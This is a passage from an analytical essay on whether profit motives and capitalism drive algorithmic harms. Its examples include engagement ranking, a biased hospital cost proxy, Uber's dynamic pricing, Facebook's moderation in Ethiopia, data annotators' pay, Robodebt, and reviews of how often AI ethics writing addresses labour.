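By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The last two rows matter most for the argument about incentives. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Users slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets. The commercial objective therefore conflicted with users' stated wishes on politics and roughly agreed with them elsewhere.

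Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked posts by what users say they want might please them more but do little for political understanding. This part of the study was exploratory, and half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking.

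The researchers measured immediate reactions to single tweets and did not assign anyone to use a particular feed over time. Evidence on lasting effects is mixed. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months had no significant effect on how users felt about the opposing party. In a more targeted experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. They randomly assigned users to have hostile and anti-democratic posts moved either up or down. This changed feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

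The two experiments are compatible, because replacing a whole ranking changes much more than the amount of hostility in it. They suggest that engagement ranking does some harm by favouring hostile posts, and that showing the newest posts first does not solve the problem. The effect on any one user is small, but two points across tens of millions of users might matter.

### Predicting cost in place of need

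In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a well-known study in *Science* of a badly chosen measure. Many American hospitals used a commercial program to pick out patients who needed extra help from nurses and doctors. The program estimated how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its estimates were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. The program therefore scored Black patients as healthier than they were.

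At the score at which the program automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that selecting equally ill patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A business measure clearly caused harm here, but nobody gained from the racial gap. Hospitals ran these programmes partly to prevent expensive emergencies, so they had a financial reason to enrol the sickest patients. When the researchers told the manufacturer about the bias, it worked with them on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The cause seems to have been a convenient proxy that nobody had checked, and a non-profit hospital with the same billing records could have chosen the same proxy.

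Regulators have responded slowly. In 2019 New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program. A 2024 federal health department rule gave hospitals and insurers receiving federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The rule does not forbid predicting cost, and there seems to be no public count of how many tools still predict it.

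### Uber's fares and drivers' pay

Uber's drivers are users of its app as well as workers. The company used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which its software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

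Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data protection law to gather the records that 258 drivers were entitled to request from Uber. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

After inflation, average pay per hour logged in fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber's measure excludes time spent waiting for a request, and by that measure pay fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or repairs. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. Waiting time costs Uber nothing, and in most months since 2023 drivers have spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers.

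Uber says that its average cut has stayed stable, and the mean in the records was indeed still 25 per cent. But the median cut rose to 29 per cent, and Uber took larger shares of the more expensive trips. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under the old scheme. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent between 2020–22 and 2023–24, from £8.47 to £11.70. Inflation may explain some of the increase, as British consumer prices rose by about a fifth.

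Dynamic pricing explains the change in Uber's cut, because the old scheme fixed it. Whether it also explains the fall in pay is less clear, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause. Their volunteers had also joined a campaign group's scheme, so they may have had more complaints than most drivers. Nobody outside Uber knows what the software optimises. On some trips Uber pays the driver more than the whole fare, so the software could be designed either to keep cheap rides available or to make the most money.

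### Facebook in Ethiopia

A case in Kenya's High Court concerns both how posts are ranked and how many people check them. In October 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts falsely accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of supporting Tigrayan militants. They gave his home address, and one urged readers to "drink his blood". His son, Abrham Meareg, said he kept reporting the posts (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*). Three weeks after the first post, men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Eight days after the murder, Facebook told Abrham that the posts had broken its rules.

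Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International researcher who had received death threats on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They complain that Facebook failed to remove dangerous posts and that its algorithm recommended content amounting to propaganda for war (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, Kenya Law, 2025). They want an apology, changes to Facebook's ranking so that hateful posts spread less, and more moderators. They also want a 300 billion shilling (about $2.4 billion) fund for victims (*Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*, Katiba Institute, 2025).

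Foxglove, which supports the case, says Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia at the time, who spoke three of the country's 86 languages. Meta has said it employs people with local knowledge, is improving its ability to catch harmful posts in four Ethiopian languages, and treats Ethiopia as a high priority although less than a tenth of the country's people use Facebook.

Meta's last point is stronger than it seems. Ethiopia had about 120 million people, so each of the 25 moderators covered at most 480,000 users. Meta then reported around 15,000 reviewers for almost three billion users worldwide, or roughly one for every 190,000. If Facebook had five million Ethiopian users, Ethiopia had about as many moderators per user as the worldwide average. But a country at war needs more moderators than average. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, 250 moderators working 2,000 hours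 a year would have cost about $6 million, when Meta's annual profit was more than $39 billion.

Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, provide better evidence about the company's priorities. The New York Times reported, based on these documents, that Facebook spent 87 per cent of its global budget for classifying misinformation on the United States, although North Americans made up about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook called the figure incomplete. In 2022, researchers working with Global Witness, a campaign group and an interested party in the case, tested the company's checks by submitting 12 advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic. Facebook approved them all.

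Gathimba adds that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts in Ethiopia because removal would have lowered its measure of "meaningful social interactions". If the court accepts this, the commercial objective would explain the weak moderation as well as the ranking. Still, extra moderators might not have saved the professor, since his son had already reported the posts, and failing to act on reports is as much a problem of priorities as of staff numbers.

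Meta's defence so far has mostly been that Kenyan courts lack jurisdiction, as it also argues in the moderators' cases. It says that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts, and that Sama stopped moderating for it in Nairobi in March 2023, three months after the suit began. On 3 April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case because the Nairobi centre was operating when the petitioners filed. The judge also found the questions important enough for a panel and sent the file to the Chief Justice to appoint one, as Amnesty International reported.

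Meta appealed, and in October 2026 Foxglove was still waiting for the Court of Appeal's decision. The High Court set 12 November to hear Meta's arguments against letting the petitioners add new evidence. Nearly four years after the suit began, no court has decided whether Facebook's ranking spread the posts or whether the killers acted on them. Abrham Meareg says the killers cited what they had read on Facebook. If he can prove this, it would be unusually direct evidence, since most claims that social media caused violence rest on timing alone.

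### Pay, speed and the quality of labels

Bad working conditions could harm users as well as annotators if tired and hurried people produce worse labels. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars, along with 22 managers and engineers. Annotators described daily targets that rose as soon as they could meet them and deadlines that followed the client's timetable. This pressure seems likely to cause mistakes, but interviews cannot show how accurate the labels were.

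Experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that higher pay improves the quality of online workers' output. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) randomly varied the pay for simple tasks on Mechanical Turk, such as putting traffic photographs in chronological order. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. Leib Litman and colleagues (2015) found that higher pay improved the quality of survey answers from workers in India, who were more likely to need the money, but not from Americans.

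Piece rates may partly explain why higher pay often fails to improve work. If a client doubles the price of a task from five cents to ten, careless answers also earn twice as much, so the reward for rushing rises too. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality in tasks such as proofreading, where extra effort finds more errors, but not in tasks where extra effort makes little difference.

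Time limits do not always make crowdworkers' judgements worse. Eddy Maddalena and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Their judgements agreed best with those of experts when they had only 25 to 30 seconds, perhaps because the limit kept them concentrating. But these tasks were short and simple, whereas modern annotators may spend hours checking a legal argument. Deadlines probably matter more for difficult work. Some American raters, for example, regularly skipped tasks for lack of time.

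Low pay for simple labelling often doesn't make AI worse, so a lead firm that cares only about quality may have little reason to pay more. Critics should therefore be careful about arguing that low pay produces bad AI. The case for better pay has to rest mainly on what the firm owes the workers.

### Instructions and power

Errors in training data can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Mihir Parmar and colleagues (2023) examined 14 language datasets and found that annotators copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, which made models trained on the data look more capable than they were. Paying these annotators more would presumably not have prevented the copying.

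Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) showed how a similar problem affects users. In the hate speech datasets they studied, annotators often labelled tweets in African American English as offensive when they were not. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Clients had left out this one sentence of context, and the omission harmed speakers of the dialect.

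Milagros Miceli and Julián Posada argue that this kind of bias reflects power at work. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), they studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, using 210 sets of instructions and 55 interviews. In their account, clients write their own view of the world into the categories, and workers who depend on the income and fear rejection follow those categories even when they seem wrong. The software offers only the permitted answers and scores workers on how well they match. The finished labels look like neutral facts, and engineers who find a problem blame the annotators' prejudices. In another paper, with Tianling Yang, Miceli and Posada suggest that researchers often talk about "bias" when they mean power.

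Smart and colleagues add that annotators in poorer countries often apply social categories from richer ones, with little chance to question them. This argument is persuasive for contested categories, such as what counts as hateful or which race a face belongs to, but much weaker for tasks like outlining a pedestrian in a street scene. Clients also have legitimate reasons to want annotators to follow instructions. A platform that bans a slur needs moderators to apply the ban whether or not they agree with it, and annotators have prejudices of their own.

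Miceli and Posada show that workers have little say, but they do not compare the labels of workers who can object with those of workers who can't. A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether being able to object changes the labels, by letting half of a team discuss doubtful cases with the client and comparing the two halves' labels. Sama allowed a limited form of this discussion by referring unclear cases to the client.

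### Harm without a profit motive

Governments, which have no shareholders, have caused some of the worst algorithmic harms on record. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which compared benefit payments with tax records and assumed that people had earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Their tax record would show A$13,000, which the program would spread over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. They would then appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

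The agency claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way before the government abandoned the method. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Private debt collectors earned money from it, but ministers and officials created it to save public money.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded repayment of everything they had received. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the authority's model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. One of Colón Vargas's own examples also comes from the public sector, a program that scores families for child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county does not sell anything, but its program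 could give a mother a worse score for using public assistance to pay for counselling.

These cases show that this kind of harm doesn't require a profit motive. They don't refute Estrada, who says only that the worst failures usually have one, and nobody seems to have counted. But they suggest a different account of the cause. The Australian agency and the hospital program both used a number they already had instead of the one they needed. The people harmed were poor, ill or foreign and had little power to object, while those who chose the method suffered few of the consequences. The pursuit of profit can produce these conditions, but so can pressure to deliver budget savings, which Robodebt's planners faced.

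### Pressure from advertisers and courts

The profit motive can also push companies to reduce harm. In 2017, after newspapers found advertisements beside extremist videos, large brands stopped advertising on YouTube. By the end of the year Google had promised to increase the number of people working on harmful content to more than 10,000. In July 2020 over 1,000 companies paused advertising on Facebook in protest against hate speech, but this had much less effect. Facebook changed some of its rules, but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in the next quarter because it has millions of small advertisers who did not take part.

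Advertisers mostly care about what appears next to their brands in the markets where they sell. This gives a social media company a good reason to moderate English-language feeds, but almost no reason to hire moderators who speak Tigrinya. Advertisers therefore put the least pressure on Facebook in the places where its moderation was weakest.

Lawsuits can address harms that advertisers ignore. *Meta's $18 billion settlement*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that in 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, and that a judge added $567 million. That August, Meta agreed to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively. The payment is up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative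 $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If the court approves, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed that is not personalised.

These terms directly reduce the time that Meta sells to advertisers, so liability has changed its commercial objective for at least some users. But the change is limited. The payments average $1.7 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of Meta's 2024 profit. The states had sought $200 billion, and Meta's shares rose after the announcement, according to The Guardian's *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). The terms do not change adults' feeds or moderation in Ethiopia. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that design that holds young people's attention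 is "the business model working as intended".

Meta (2026) says the limits will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This claim is convenient for Meta, which would otherwise lose teenagers' time to its rivals, but it is probably true, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. The states seem to have accepted it, since the daily limit on Meta's apps will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree to similar terms.

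## Capitalism as an enabling condition of harm

In its argument about TikTok and YouTube, Meta puts part of the blame on competition, which no single company controls. Estrada makes a much larger claim of this kind, calling capitalism "the enabling condition" of the oppression and exploitation of marginalised people. This claim is hard to test because almost every company that critics complain about operates under capitalism.

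### Conditions and causes

The psychology paper *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) uses a plane crash to show that logic alone cannot separate a cause from an enabling condition. Investigators blame a faulty part rather than gravity, although both were necessary for the crash and neither would have produced it alone.

If the men who killed Meareg Amare in Ethiopia acted on what they had read about him on Facebook, the trigger was the posts that accused him and gave his address. Calling capitalism an enabling condition means only that it made the murder possible or more likely. A sufficient cause would lead to such a murder whenever it was present, and capitalism isn't one, since Facebook is also run for profit in Norway without leading to such murders. A root cause lies behind the nearer causes, so the harm would return in another form if only the nearer causes were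 fixed. Anyone who concludes that such murders will continue until capitalism ends is treating capitalism as a root cause, and that claim needs a further argument.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a role that seems to fit capitalism better than any of these. Lightning isn't necessary for forest fires, because a cigarette can start one, and it isn't sufficient, because the forest must be dry. But it is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together are enough. In the same way, an advertising business, a ranking system that favours angry posts, too few moderators and a civil war might together be enough to get people killed, and might not be enough without the advertising business. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal had a different set of conditions, with pressure on public budgets in place of the profit motive. If this is right, capitalism is an enabling condition of some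 algorithmic harm, and Estrada goes too far in calling it "the" enabling condition.

Philosophers disagree about why gravity seems like a background condition rather than a cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote about causation in the law, thought that people pick out whatever is abnormal as the cause. Oxygen is usually a background condition of a fire, but in a laboratory that excludes oxygen, a leak of it would be the cause. Mackie added that people are more reluctant to call something a cause if they consider it proper. Part of the disagreement about capitalism may therefore be moral. A person who thinks private ownership is the proper way to run an economy will see a reckless executive as the cause of a harm, while a socialist will see private ownership as the cause.

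### Compared with what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a view on which whether something counts as a cause or as background depends on which alternatives the speaker has in mind. Cheng and Novick's probabilistic version of this idea compares how often the effect occurs when a factor is present with how often it occurs when the factor is absent, within the set of cases the speaker is considering. If the set contains only private companies in market economies, capitalism never varies, so it counts as background.

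Suppose that 40 per cent of annotators at private firms earn less than a living wage, compared with 35 per cent of those working for public agencies. If the two groups were otherwise alike, private ownership would raise the risk by five percentage points. If the share was 60 per cent in countries with weak labour law and 15 per cent in otherwise similar countries with strong law, weak law would raise the risk by 45 points. These figures are invented, but a critic who blames capitalism needs real ones like them, or at least a clear idea of what the comparison group would be.

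Whether capitalism counts as an enabling condition of a harm can depend on the alternative it is compared with. A private Facebook with ten times as many moderators for Ethiopia might have removed the posts about Meareg Amare in time. A Facebook owned by the Ethiopian state might have been worse, because the government was fighting in the war. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (Daly, Devitt and Mann, 2021) says that the best outcome may require "contesting and replacing neoliberal capitalism", but this could mean replacing it with socialism or with a more heavily regulated capitalism like Sweden's in the 1960s. Only socialism would get rid of capitalism as defined here.

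### Rival diagnoses

The Marxist account blames the private ownership of the technology. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that AI could become what Marx called a general condition of production, something every business needs, like railways or electricity. They call it the "means of cognition". In an interview with Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford predicts that, perhaps over centuries, workers will become less important to production and lose their bargaining power. He proposes refusing the technology in its present form, through strikes and protests, and eventually expropriating the industry.

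Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (*Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, 2026) want to take the big American technology companies away from their owners and have communities plan the use of AI, counting both the labour that keeps the networks running and the damage to the environment. Counting that labour would be a real change, because a lead firm's accounts record what it pays moderators but leave out harms such as nightmares. But a planned economy would still need people to look at violent posts, and planners can also set bad hours and low pay. The prediction about labour is also hard to test because it could take centuries to come true. So far, companies have been increasing their spending on human data.

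*Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism* (Fox, 2024) gives a better explanation of how the system could cause harm that nobody intends. Fox points out that companies in a competitive market can't be sure of their future sales, and pass this uncertainty on to their staff as insecure work. This describes an outsourcing firm in Nairobi fairly well. Fox hopes to contain these effects and doesn't think capitalism must lead to communism.

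In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff blames a particular kind of business. She argues that companies such as Google take records of people's behaviour without real consent, use them to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. She wants democratic governments to outlaw this trade, which would leave most of capitalism in place. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes her broader claim that technology in a capitalist society "always will be an expression of the economic objectives" behind it, but this is true of harmless technology as well.

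Zuboff's theory fits engagement ranking but explains little about annotators' pay. Anthropic sells access to its models, not predictions about its users, and it still needs human data. Mühlhoff (2025) comes closer in *The Ethics of AI*, arguing that today's AI depends on data that people produce for little or no pay. This groups users with annotators, although annotators usually have far more at stake.

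Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the same collection of data "data colonialism". They compare it with the seizure of land and resources that helped to pay for industrial capitalism, and they count China as well as the United States among the new colonial powers. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) report in *Decolonial AI* that Couldry and Mejias propose six tasks, including rethinking what data is for and creating new kinds of social relations. The comparison is weakest on force, because colonial powers took land by conquest, while people mostly accept an app's terms, even if they hardly read them.

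Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's AI company DeepMind, apply the colonial idea to data workers. They define algorithmic exploitation as taking advantage of people "by unfair or unethical means, for the asymmetrical benefit of these industries". This definition depends on a separate theory of what counts as unfair. Their examples include annotators in countries with little labour law, and Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection was weaker there. They suggest that developers should question the assumptions in their work, learn from marginalised communities and help to build political solidarity, none of which would directly raise anyone's pay.

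In both examples the companies took advantage of weak law. Mohamed and colleagues trace weak labour law partly to colonial history, so their explanation overlaps with that of economists who blame weak institutions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology doesn't automatically make workers better off. In Britain's industrial revolution, output grew for decades before most workers gained much, and their position improved only when they had more bargaining power and wider voting rights. Acemoglu and Johnson want stronger unions, a tax on digital advertising, the break-up of the largest technology companies and subsidies for technology that makes workers more useful, all of which are compatible with capitalism.

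| What the diagnosis blames | Comparison that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership of AI | Private companies and public or non-profit ones | Similar pay and injury in both |
| Selling predictions about users | Companies funded by advertising and by subscriptions | Similar harm to users from both |
| Colonial inequality | Former colonies and equally poor places elsewhere | Similar conditions in both |
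| Weak institutions and market power | Places with strong and weak unions, laws and competition | Similar conditions in both |

### Market structure in two models

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that whether a monopoly over AI is bad for workers depends on which workers, though critics often assume it must be. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as people who do routine coding or translation. Others, such as software engineers, are needed both to build AI and to use it.

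The table shows a simple version of the model, with two groups of equal size and AI that only the engineers can build. One hour of an engineer's time produces enough AI to do four hours of the other group's work. Total output before AI is 100.

| | Before AI | Many AI companies | One AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of workers whom AI can replace | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Pay of workers who complement AI | 50 | 100 | 72 |
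| AI companies' profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |

The monopolist makes less AI so it can charge more. It therefore hires fewer engineers, whose pay rises less than it would under competition. But the higher price also means AI competes less with the workers it can replace, so they lose less. Breaking up the monopoly would cut these workers' pay from 35 to 25 unless the government shared out the gains.

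With redistribution, competition is better for both groups because there is more to share. If the government taxes the engineers until the other group is back at 50, the engineers keep 75 under competition and 57 under monopoly. A tax on the monopolist's profit could not cover the other group's loss alone, since the profit is 12 and the loss is 15. In Jackson and Kanik's simulations, the profit covers the loss only when an engineer's hour replaces about six hours of other people's work.

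Many annotators probably belong in the first group. Jackson and Kanik mention that workers whom AI can replace may also help train and check it. But the government they describe taxes and compensates people within a single economy. The United States could tax engineers in California to help translators in Ohio, but an annotator in Nairobi would get nothing.

*Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) examines what happens to wages when a single provider has a monopoly on data that lets companies predict how profitable they will be. The provider can withhold some of the data to raise its price. Without the data, companies have to choose their equipment before they know how well they will do, although they can hire workers later.

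Whether workers lose when the monopolist restricts data depends on how easily equipment can replace them. If equipment and workers must be used together, a successful company that bought too little equipment can't make use of more workers. Better data would prevent this and raise wages, so workers lose from the restriction. If equipment easily replaces workers, a successful company without data hires many people because it is too late to buy machines, so workers gain from the restriction. In between, the monopolist sells to everyone and wages are the same as under competition. If companies' revenue grows by 0.8 per cent for every 1 per cent they add to both equipment and labour, this middle range covers at least elasticities of substitution from 1 to 5, where the elasticity measures how readily companies swap equipment for labour, or the reverse, when their relative prices change.

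Groh cites evidence that the real elasticity is below 1 and concludes that market power over data may harm workers. However, Groh proves this harm only when the elasticity is below some unspecified threshold lower than 1. The data Groh studies are business forecasts, not labelled examples, so the result doesn't directly apply to annotators.

Private companies own the technology in every version of both models. The models can therefore show what a monopoly does within capitalism, but they can't compare capitalism with another system.

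### Changing one thing at a time

Ownership has varied a little in practice. Sama was a non-profit when it began labelling data for Meta, and OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board when it hired Sama to label violent text in 2021. Non-profit control didn't prevent pay of under $2 an hour. This is only weak evidence against blaming private ownership, because OpenAI had investors who expected a return and was competing with companies that had no such board.

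Mechanical Turk would allow a cleaner test because universities and companies both hire the same workers there, sometimes for similar tasks. If universities paid just as little, the profit motive would be a poor explanation for low pay on the site. Academic clients have also been criticised, and in 2014 workers helped write guidelines asking them to pay fairly. But the comparison would cover only the buyers, since Amazon would still own the marketplace.

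The effect of labour law on pay is harder to isolate. American annotators earn far more than Kenyans for similar work, but the two countries differ in general wages, prices and unemployment as well as in law. The EU's Platform Work Directive would be a better test. Suppose that over the next two years the effective pay of Outlier contractors rises by $3 an hour in Portugal and by $1 in Britain, which is outside the EU. The directive would be responsible for about $2 of the Portuguese rise, if nothing else affecting pay changed differently in the two countries and Outlier didn't move the work elsewhere.

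Strong labour law helps only the people it covers. Finland has powerful unions, but in 2019 Finnish prisoners labelled text for the start-up Vainu.

Laws about content have changed how many moderators a company employs. From 2018 Germany could fine large social networks up to €50 million for failing to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts. A British parliamentary committee reported the next year that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, although fewer than one in 50 of its users lived there. Some of those moderators probably reviewed posts from other countries. Facebook had the same owners and the same advertising business in Germany as in Ethiopia, so the German case is good evidence that law can change a company's behaviour without a change of economic system. But Germany is a rich market that Facebook would not want to leave, and a similar law in Ethiopia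 would have given a government at war a powerful tool for censorship.

In the Mechanical Turk experiments, clients had great power over pay even though there were many of them, so competition can't be judged just by counting buyers. Breaking up Google wouldn't necessarily help annotators if they still couldn't compare jobs or refuse a bad one.

China is a possible comparison, since its government directs the AI industry more closely than the American government does. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities to host data annotation bases. But annotation in China has had similar problems to those elsewhere. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported in 2023 that vocational students were labelling data in poorly paid internships they needed to graduate.

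State direction evidently doesn't guarantee decent conditions, but China is a poor test of whether capitalism is to blame. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are private, profit-seeking companies, and Dyer-Witheford describes them as counterparts of Google and Amazon, with both groups receiving government subsidies. China also bans independent unions, so a critic could blame profit, the state or the lack of unions for the students' treatment. A better test would compare people in the same city who work for Chinese and American clients. In Nairobi, moderators for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, joined the same union as moderators for Meta, which suggests that they had similar complaints, but nobody seems to have compared their pay and health.

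### The benefits of markets

Defenders of markets can accept that capitalism enables harm and point out that it also enables a great deal of good. Oxygen enables fires, but that isn't reason enough to get rid of it. The strongest evidence for this good is probably China, where the World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty in the four decades after the government began to allow private business and foreign trade.

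Data work is a small part of this story. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that it can bring economic development and flexible hours, and the randomised study of Sama's applicants found large gains in earnings for people referred for its jobs. These workers were better off with the job than with no job.

Critics can reply, as they do to the mutual-benefit defence of low pay, that unemployment isn't the only alternative. The Chinese state also kept control of the banks and much of heavy industry throughout, so China's success doesn't support leaving markets alone. But it counts heavily against the belief that abolishing private business would help the poor, and Marxists who favour planning need to explain why their version would do better than China's did before 1978.

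Users have gained too. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated that its users gained $97 billion in 2024. Survey answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable, but even a quarter of that figure would be more than three times the $7 billion a year that doubling the pay for human data might cost. Large benefits to users are a good reason to keep the technology, and they also mean users could afford to pay a little more for it.

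For social media, people's willingness to pay can be misleading. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many were using TikTok partly because others did, so the $59 reflected their wish not to be left out as well as their enjoyment of the videos. Chatbots are less likely to trap people this way because they are useful even to someone whose friends have never tried one.

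## How much AI ethics has said about capital and labour

Arguments about the harms and benefits of capitalism are much older than AI, but Estrada complained in 2020 that AI ethics had struggled to take them up. Other researchers have counted papers and guidelines, and their results depend heavily on which texts they included and what they looked for.

Someone writing about AI could deal with labour or capital in at least four ways:

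- They could study work under AI, meaning the effects of software on people at work, such as drivers whose pay an algorithm sets.
- They could study data work, including its pay and conditions.
- They could study corporate power, meaning the influence of a few large companies over AI, its rules and the research on it.
- They could study capital, meaning how private ownership and the search for a return shape what companies build and who gets the gains.

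A guideline that urges governments to retrain office workers addresses AI's effect on work, but it does nothing about pay in Nairobi. A researcher who counts it as attention to labour will find less neglect than Estrada did.

Keyword searches are quick but unreliable. Qin and Cheon looked for research on labour in the main journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They found 483 papers with "labor" or "labour" in the title or abstract, but kept only 223 because the rest had little to do with working conditions, wages or labour relations. Some merely called a method "labor-intensive". Searching for other words, such as "worker", "workplace" and "Marx", added 90 relevant papers. A search for "labor" in FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 would turn up Ingber and Andalibi's paper on software that reads emotions in job interviews, because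 its subtitle includes "emotional labor".

### Ethics guidelines

Companies, governments and research bodies published dozens of AI ethics guidelines in the late 2010s. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 of the best known. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises the comparison and lists the eight most common themes. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 82 per cent of the guidelines and accountability in 77 per cent, but neither labour nor corporate power was among the eight. Hagendorff also checked for the hidden costs of AI, including labelling and content moderation, and found that hardly any of the guidelines covered them.

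Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines and found 11 principles. Only five appeared in more than half of the guidelines: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Solidarity appeared least often, in six, mostly in connection with AI's effects on jobs.

Hagendorff found solidarity in half of the guidelines, while Jobin and colleagues found it in 7 per cent. Hagendorff's category was much broader and also covered inclusion and social cohesion. A review of 47 guidelines from 2022, which *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) summarises, found fairness in only 20, or 43 per cent. The percentage from any one review is therefore a poor measure of how much attention a topic gets. But labour and capital were not among the leading themes in any of the three reviews.

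In *Politics by Automatic Means?*, Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at four sets of principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, affirmed international labour rights. UNESCO encouraged governments to monitor AI's effects on those rights, and the European Parliament named workers as one of nine groups with a stake in AI. Only the fourth, an American executive order, left work out. Cole and colleagues still write that work and employment are "conspicuously absent" from the guidelines, which overstates their own comparison. The description fits data work better, since these provisions mostly concern people whose jobs AI may change.

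Cole and colleagues also object that the principles take private ownership and "capitalist social relations" for granted. They do, but so do food safety rules. Governments that write guidance for companies have little reason to ask whether the companies should exist. Academic papers are a better test of Estrada's complaint, because scholars are free to ask that question.

### Fifty-eight papers on work

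Cole and colleagues also searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and reported that only 58 papers discussed AI ethics in relation to work and employment. How small that number is depends on what it is compared with.

| Papers in the comparison | Number | The 58 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All results for "AI ethics" | 2,922 | 2% |
| Results for "AI ethics" and "work" | 1,321 | 4% |
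| Those of the 1,321 in the social sciences | 309 | 19% |

The last row is the fair comparison, because the 58 come from the 309 social science papers. To get 2 per cent, one has to assume that none of the 1,012 papers in other subjects that contained "work" was about employment. "Work" is also a poor filter, because academics in every subject write about "future work" and "previous work".

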